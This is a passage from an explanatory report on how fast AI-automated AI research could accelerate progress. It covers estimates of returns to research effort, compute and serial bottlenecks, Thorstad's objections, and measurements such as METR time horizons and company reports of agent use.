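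Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold too. Forethought collects earlier results from Epoch AI that range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They give about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first.

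All the estimates for AI come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that this probably makes *r* look too high, because some software gains, such as the transformer's, depend on bigger computers. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower *r* further. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which makes *r* look too low. The evidence favors an *r* above 1, but it hardly supports more confidence in that than Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent.

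### From returns to months

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an *r* of about 1.39. The rest takes four steps:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is A^0.39. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
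2. Each doubling takes 1 ÷ 1.31 as long as the last, or about 76 percent.
3. For progress to become ten times as fast, *A* must double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast better software doubles training efficiency. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on.

Adding up the nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

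By then, software would be about 500 times as good as at the start, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks. Under the same formula, software would become infinitely good less than two months later, so the formula must fail at about this point, if not earlier.

The 17-month figure depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data are too thin to estimate the two exponents well, and call a λ above 1 unrealistic because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The table uses lower values of λ and keeps *r* at 1.39.

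| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

If extra researchers help as little as λ = 0.5 implies, a tenfold acceleration takes nearly four years, even though *r* hasn't changed.

The starting pace also matters. Chan and colleagues start from the present rate of progress, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would presumably speed up progress immediately. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8, before the feedback loop speeds it up further. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, each later doubling would be proportionally shorter, and progress would become another ten times faster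 in less than four months.

### Rounds of improvement

Ord objects that such calculations treat improvement as continuous. He writes the growth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, but his *r*, written *s* here, is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, and not the ratio λ/β. With Chan and colleagues' figures, *r* and *s* are both about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.25, *r* would be 2 and *s* would be 1.25. *s* is above 1 exactly when *r* is, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up.

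When *s* is above 1, the equation takes *A* to infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In reality, improvement comes in rounds, because an AI helps to build a successor that can't contribute until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to travel that distance each time.

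If every round of improvement takes the same time, software quality stays finite at every date, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Suppose quality starts at 10 and each six-month round squares it. Over two years, it rises to 100, then 10,000, then 10⁸, then 10¹⁶. This is far faster than exponential growth, but still finite at every date. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

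Ord proves that a singularity requires exactly two things:

- The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time.
- The gains must eventually carry quality past every limit.

Solomonoff's model meets both conditions, since its rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. With those rounds, there would be a singularity even if each one improved quality by only the same fixed amount. But if the rounds lasted 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity even if every round multiplied quality by a billion. So the rounds have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite.

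The speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as the gain per round. In the Chicago reactor of 1942, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because the reaction couldn't grow without the 0.6 percent that came out with a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the reactor had reached the same multiplication factor without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about a thousand times as fast with the same gain per round.

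Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum length removes the singularity, but growth could still be fast. Suppose each generation doubles software quality, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 25 percent less time than the one before. Without a minimum, quality would reach infinity after four years. If no generation can take less than a month, quality rises about 4,000-fold in the first four years and about 4,000-fold every year after that.

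Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could well follow this pattern. Progress would start exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over and rounds of improvement got shorter, progress would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, it would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off. This could happen well below the physical limits of intelligence, for instance because of limits in neural networks or the available training data.

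Measurements over a short period can't show whether a singularity is coming. If software improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on, growth would accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date. Many people would still take the first few months for the start of a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for large training runs.

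A measure can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose people rate an AI by how many tasks it completes between mistakes. When it stops making mistakes, its score becomes infinite, yet it has only gone from, say, 99.9 to 100 percent correct on those tasks.

Ord stresses that none of this makes self-improving AI slow or safe. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade of progress.

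### Software, chip design and chip production

How soon an improvement helps with the next one depends on what AI improves.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before AI research speeds up | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Developers update the AI or train a new one | Seconds to months |
| Chip design | Existing factories make the new chips, and data centres install them | Probably a year or more |
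| Chip production | Engineers develop new machines and build new factories | Years to decades |

The delays vary widely, even within software. Ord estimates that an AI can redesign the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, while a better method for the initial training takes months to take effect. He expects the quickest improvements to run out soon, because they leave the model itself unchanged. In hardware, he thinks developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades.

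Better software also gets more out of every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only as new chips are bought. Suppose a new design is twice as fast at the same price, and the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year. If developers buy only the new chips, the world has 1.6 times as much computing power after one year as it would have had with the old design, and 1.85 times as much after two. Software that was twice as efficient would double the number of AI researchers that developers could run as soon as they installed it.

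Research effort has higher returns for chips than for software. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate that *r*, which measures these returns, has been about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both figures may be too high. They also count all research spending, not just labour, which raises them compared with the software estimates. AI that improved chips could therefore speed up progress greatly over decades. But if every round of improvement takes years, it can't produce a takeoff that lasts months. A takeoff that fast would have to come from software, or from robots that built factories far faster than people do.

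Growth in hardware can sustain a software feedback loop that would otherwise fade. Suppose *r* is 0.7 for software and AI does all the research, but the stock of chips keeps doubling every nine months. More chips can run more AI researchers, which offsets the rising difficulty of improving the software. In the standard model, software's growth rate then settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of the chip stock, or about 2.3 times. Software quality would double about every four months, close to the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues start from. That pace would last only as long as companies could afford to expand the stock of chips so quickly.

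## What could slow the feedback loop

The standard model of a software intelligence explosion has one scarce input, research labour, which AI could supply in enormous quantities. Real AI research also requires chips for experiments, months of training, suitable data and perhaps some work that AI can't do. If any of these stayed scarce, millions of automated researchers might achieve far less than the model predicts.

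### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works. This takes chips, and a software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen with a fixed stock of chips.

How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as insulation can make up for weak heating. They are complements if neither is much use without the other. For example, a bakery with one oven soon gains nothing by hiring more bakers.

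Economists describe both cases with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the weight given to computing power. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if ρ is below 0. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

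Suppose *K* stays at 1, *a* is one half, and AI makes *L* grow without limit. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ) and never passes it. For ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times the original pace.

| Research labour | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
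| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

At 32 times the present pace, a year's advances would still fit into eleven days. But improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so progress starts to slow once adding labour stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if labour and computing are complements, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

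Fixed computing makes an explosion harder even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, because the returns to research effort, *r*, must be above 1 divided by labour's weight. If computing has two thirds of the weight and labour one third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, *r* must be above 3, which is higher than nearly all published estimates for AI.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries, especially manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

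The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, can be estimated from prices. If staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will increase its computing per employee by σ percent. One such estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. An intelligence explosion would then need only an *r* above 1.

But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a very large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ by measuring research computing as the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

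Both answers are based on the same change in spending, in which the companies moved money from staff to computing over the decade. They may have been switching to the cheaper input, since the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so they may instead have been paying more and more for something they couldn't do without.

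The data are too weak to decide between these explanations. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing most of the companies used for research. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore rests on an assumption, which they warn could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate also has a problem, because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't happen if the plain computing version is right.

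### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers estimates of ρ from the wider economy. They range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times the present pace of progress. The estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would keep progress below six times the present pace. Davidson gives several reasons to think that AI research has a higher ceiling, or none.

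The economic estimates typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI might multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also cover only changes in the number of workers, but AIs doing research would become smarter and faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

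Bottlenecks also tend to weaken with time, as firms find ways to use whatever has become plentiful. Over the long run, ρ = 0 fits economic growth fairly well. Factories take years or decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

Davidson also replies that better software allows more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can test twice as many models of a given ability. This doesn't help if only near-frontier experiments are informative, because the frontier models grow too. Davidson answers that software progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. That is good evidence against a rigid limit. But the number of researchers and the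 size of training runs both grew enormously over the same years, and either could have hidden the effect of fewer experiments.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling of six means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, couldn't make progress seven times as fast. He thinks they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and speed up every part of the code. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured ρ.

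He concludes that computing probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an explosion, because values of ρ in that range make little difference until labour has grown to about 100,000 times its starting level. But the table above shows a large difference at only a thousand times as much labour, where the pace is 32 at ρ = 0 and 10 at ρ = −0.2.

### Software gains that need bigger computers

Hardware could limit software progress even if experiments needed no compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain they found came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. After researchers had made these two changes, the benefit kept growing because companies bought more chips. The usual estimates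 of *r* credit all of that growth to research effort, so they are probably too high.

The share of efficiency gains that doesn't depend on scale may be tiny. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) breaks down Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9 percent a year.

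Fixing the stock of chips wouldn't reduce software progress to 9 percent a year. Old inventions that help more at larger scale would stop becoming more valuable, but a new one would be valuable immediately, because today's training runs are already huge. AI researchers might find such inventions, or many smaller ones that work at any scale. Epoch AI suspects that this would be hard, since otherwise people would have done it already.

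Better training data might let AI keep improving without much more computation. Epoch AI points to a year in which AI improved although training computation hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, AIs doing research could perhaps make a lot of progress by writing better training exercises for their successors. But the value of better data could also depend on model size. For instance, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, and became valuable only with much larger models.

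Experience with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also supports the view that near-frontier experiments matter. A researcher who helped train the model has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. If this is typical, AI researchers would still have to test their best ideas in expensive runs.

Epoch AI's essay also gives a reason to think an explosion more likely. Many estimates of *r* assume that training efficiency triples each year, but the essay's best guess is a tenfold gain, which would roughly double *r*. Its author still ended up thinking an explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent. Davidson gives 10 to 40 percent for nearly the same event, so their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

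### Training runs and work that has to wait

If every new generation of AI needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however many researchers worked on them. Ord's argument implies that a fixed minimum generation time like this would rule out a singularity but still allow very fast progress.

More chips shorten a training run only up to a point. Each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one, so some of the work has to happen in sequence. Beyond that point, more chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening a single run requires faster chips or better methods.

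One way around this, according to Chan and colleagues, is to keep improving a model after its initial training instead of starting again. Epoch AI lists one estimate that a single such technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would.

Developers can also use efficiency gains to shorten their training runs. Suppose the last run took 90 days and training has since become ten times as efficient. A developer could now train an equally good model in 9 days. A 30-day run would use a third of the last run's computation but have about 3.3 times its effective compute. The improvement would be smaller than from another 90-day run, but it would arrive two months sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much training time would slow an explosion.

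*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that the need to do things in order affects all research. In the standard model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell thinks this can't be true. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, then install and test them. AI researchers couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible setting of a model at once, because a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each limited to 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

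Only a limited amount of research labour can be useful at any moment, but better tools and organisation can raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI labour, the standard forecast still holds. If it rises more slowly than the labour supply but faster than software improves, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

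AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they learn. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this experiment on a large scale, an *r* above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion.

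### Tasks that AI can't do yet

If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

The bottleneck shrinks as AI takes over more tasks, because researchers can all move to the tasks that remain. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people produce alone. Here *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another.

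| Share of tasks only people can do | Most AI could multiply output, σ = 0 | Most AI could multiply output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 130,000 |

Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, from an economic model by Epoch AI. At that value, automating half of research makes a modest difference, and automating 99 percent removes the bottleneck for most practical purposes. An explosion depends on whether the share of research left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

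In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a whole economy. In their model, discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. Hard-to-automate tasks don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

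This answers the claim that any remaining human task must stop an explosion. It doesn't show that software alone would be enough to cause one, because the model also includes progress in hardware and the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

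Tadepalli doesn't accept the standard model's assumption that enough mediocre researchers could replace any brilliant one, so he separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks, so it improves when AI does a task better or with less computing.

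An intelligence explosion requires AI both to run on less compute and to take on new tasks. If AI needs less compute but can't take on new tasks, the people who still do those tasks become the bottleneck. If it takes on new tasks but needs as much compute as before, the same chips have to cover more work, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort, and the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

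Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. He pools several estimates to get an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks AI can complete, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time it would take a skilled person. Between 2023 and 2025, the length of task that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He calculates from the spread of lengths among METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. This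 gives returns of 3.45 for capability.

He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37 percent, capability alone in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for weak historical data.

Requiring both kinds of progress changes the forecast only slightly, since efficiency progress was fast enough in 56 percent of the draws anyway. It has a larger effect on what people need to measure. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but did in 85 percent of the draws in the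 fastest fifth.

That rate is very uncertain. The four estimates that Tadepalli pools range from the 9 percent a year that doesn't depend on scale to a 3.2-fold annual fall in the computing needed to run models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The returns for efficiency would be about 0.1 at the lower figure and about 1.4 at the higher one.

The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so a chip shortage could still prevent an explosion in draws where Tadepalli's two conditions hold. On the other hand, it makes an explosion look less likely by treating an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a cheaper worker, although such an AI might find things that no number of ordinary researchers would. AI never takes over the last human tasks in the model, so the model can't describe what would happen after full automation.

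### Data and feedback from the physical world

AI systems learned most of what they know from text on the internet and from examples that experts wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, the internet will probably not produce new data fast enough after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Experts will also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from what worked. Much of AI research also suits this method, because an AI agent can change some code and quickly test whether a small model trains better. But some research choices take much longer to check. Developers may need a large training run to find out whether an idea works at the largest scale.

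In biology and many other fields, AI may need slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. For example, cells take time to grow, no matter how clever the scientist is. So the feedback loop might produce AI that is far better than people at programming, mathematics and AI research but ordinary at work that depends on physical experiments. That would fall short of superintelligence, so takeoff would be incomplete. An AI that is superhuman at designing experiments might need fewer of them, but nobody knows how much that would help.

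Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology as much as it speeds up software. Chan and colleagues note that it would still have to wait for experiments, new supply chains and any legally required approvals.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. This is a stronger claim than Chan and colleagues make. Thorstad raises five objections, and the newer models account for some of them better than others.

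The feedback loop could slow because good ideas become harder to find. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. The newer models include this decline, but in them the supply of AI researchers also compounds, and *r* determines which effect is stronger. The decline therefore no longer rules out an explosion in theory. It could still prevent one in practice, since estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1 and nobody knows whether *r* would stay the same as software improved many thousandfold.

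His objection about bottlenecks is now somewhat weaker for human tasks, which can shrink as automation advances. It still applies to computing power, where the evidence is contradictory, and to work that has to happen in sequence.

Thorstad's third objection is that physical constraints will slow growth, and he supports it mostly with the limits of chips, such as heat, the cost of factories and the size of atoms. These are good reasons to doubt a long explosion based on hardware, but weaker reasons to doubt one based on better software for existing chips. Software must have limits too, though they may be far away. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32, which is roughly 1/500 of what Grok 4's training took. If that comparison is fair, training could become at least a few hundred times as efficient.

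He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This objection doesn't apply to the standard model, which uses the number of AI researchers rather than their intelligence.

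Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete is now a reasonable candidate. But the tasks come mostly from software work, and an AI that can finish a month-long project isn't necessarily thirty times as intelligent as one that can finish a day's work. So Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who infers enormous intelligence directly from enormous gains in efficiency.

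His remaining objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he finds little evidence in Chalmers. Chalmers's main example of small differences in ability producing large differences in results is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance. This is a single case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. It also concerns Turing's skill as a designer, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing machines.

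The estimates of *r* support the claim that AI could compress several years of progress into one. They give much less support to the claim that growth could keep accelerating until AI is as far above people as people are above mice, because they come from a short and unusual period. Thorstad warns against such extrapolation using the example of world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. In 1960, a well-known model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

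## What measurements and forecasts say about the speed

If the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to accelerate progress, each doubling of AI's abilities should take less time than the last. If the feedback is weaker, AI could still speed up research once, after which the doublings would stay about the same length or slowly get longer. These cases take a while to distinguish in data. Suppose some ability doubles in 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent more time, the same time or 10 percent less. The table shows how many times greater the ability becomes in each case.

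| Time | Each doubling 10% longer | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 8.1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 years | 41 | 102 | about 1,400 |

After a year, the three cases still differ by less than a factor of two, and most measures of AI ability have errors about that large. After two years, the differences are large enough to tell the cases apart easily.

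A sudden takeoff would appear as a step in the trend, perhaps with no warning. If a shortage of chips for experiments were holding research back, companies would use more and more AI labour while AI's abilities kept rising at the same pace. World output has kept growing at its usual rate, so it doesn't yet help tell these kinds of takeoff apart.

### The length of task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the pace. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the average time that successful human attempts took. METR then gives an AI agent six tries at each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives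 the agent a 50 percent chance of success.

For example, suppose an agent has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and those odds double each time the task length halves. It then succeeds on two-thirds of one-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is two hours and its 80 percent horizon is thirty minutes.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent will succeed half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

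METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. So the growth rate seems to have risen once and then stayed roughly the same. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to shift computing power into reinforcement learning, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

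Single measurements are much less reliable than the trend. METR (2026) reported that its suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, the best public models reached about 27 hours, close to her original guess, on a new, harder set of tasks.

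*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The analysis allowed for errors in the human times, including attempts that failed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would hardly affect the doubling time because the ratios between horizons would stay the same. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

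Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive. The growth since March 2025 is still sound on this count, because the longest horizon was already about an hour by then, and above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling in task length.

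A larger doubt is that the tasks may not represent AI research. They are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly between fields, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

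METR's November update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could therefore have a time horizon of several days and still be poor at deciding what to work on, which matters a great deal for a takeoff driven by AI research.

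### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration in four measures. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another result and repeated the process. This is a tougher test than fitting curves to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

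Progress had sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI, which combines many benchmarks), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematical ability. Two straight lines predicted these measures best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

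That pattern looks like a single speed-up from a new way of training and using models, which could have happened without AI doing any of the research. But several curves that keep getting steeper made nearly as accurate predictions, so the data couldn't rule out continuing acceleration.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, had shown no acceleration by April 2026. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Only about a year of the results came from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would also have been hard to detect. Still, the three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A speed-up in general ability should appear on WeirdML too.

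### AI labour inside the companies

Companies can directly observe AI doing research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, regardless of how much it achieves.

OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved watching over training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the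 systems that run finished models. Use grew faster than the success rate, which took seven months to double. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose nearly fourfold, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report.

In the six months before the September report, researchers still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Anthropic's figures show human supervision changing faster. The share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

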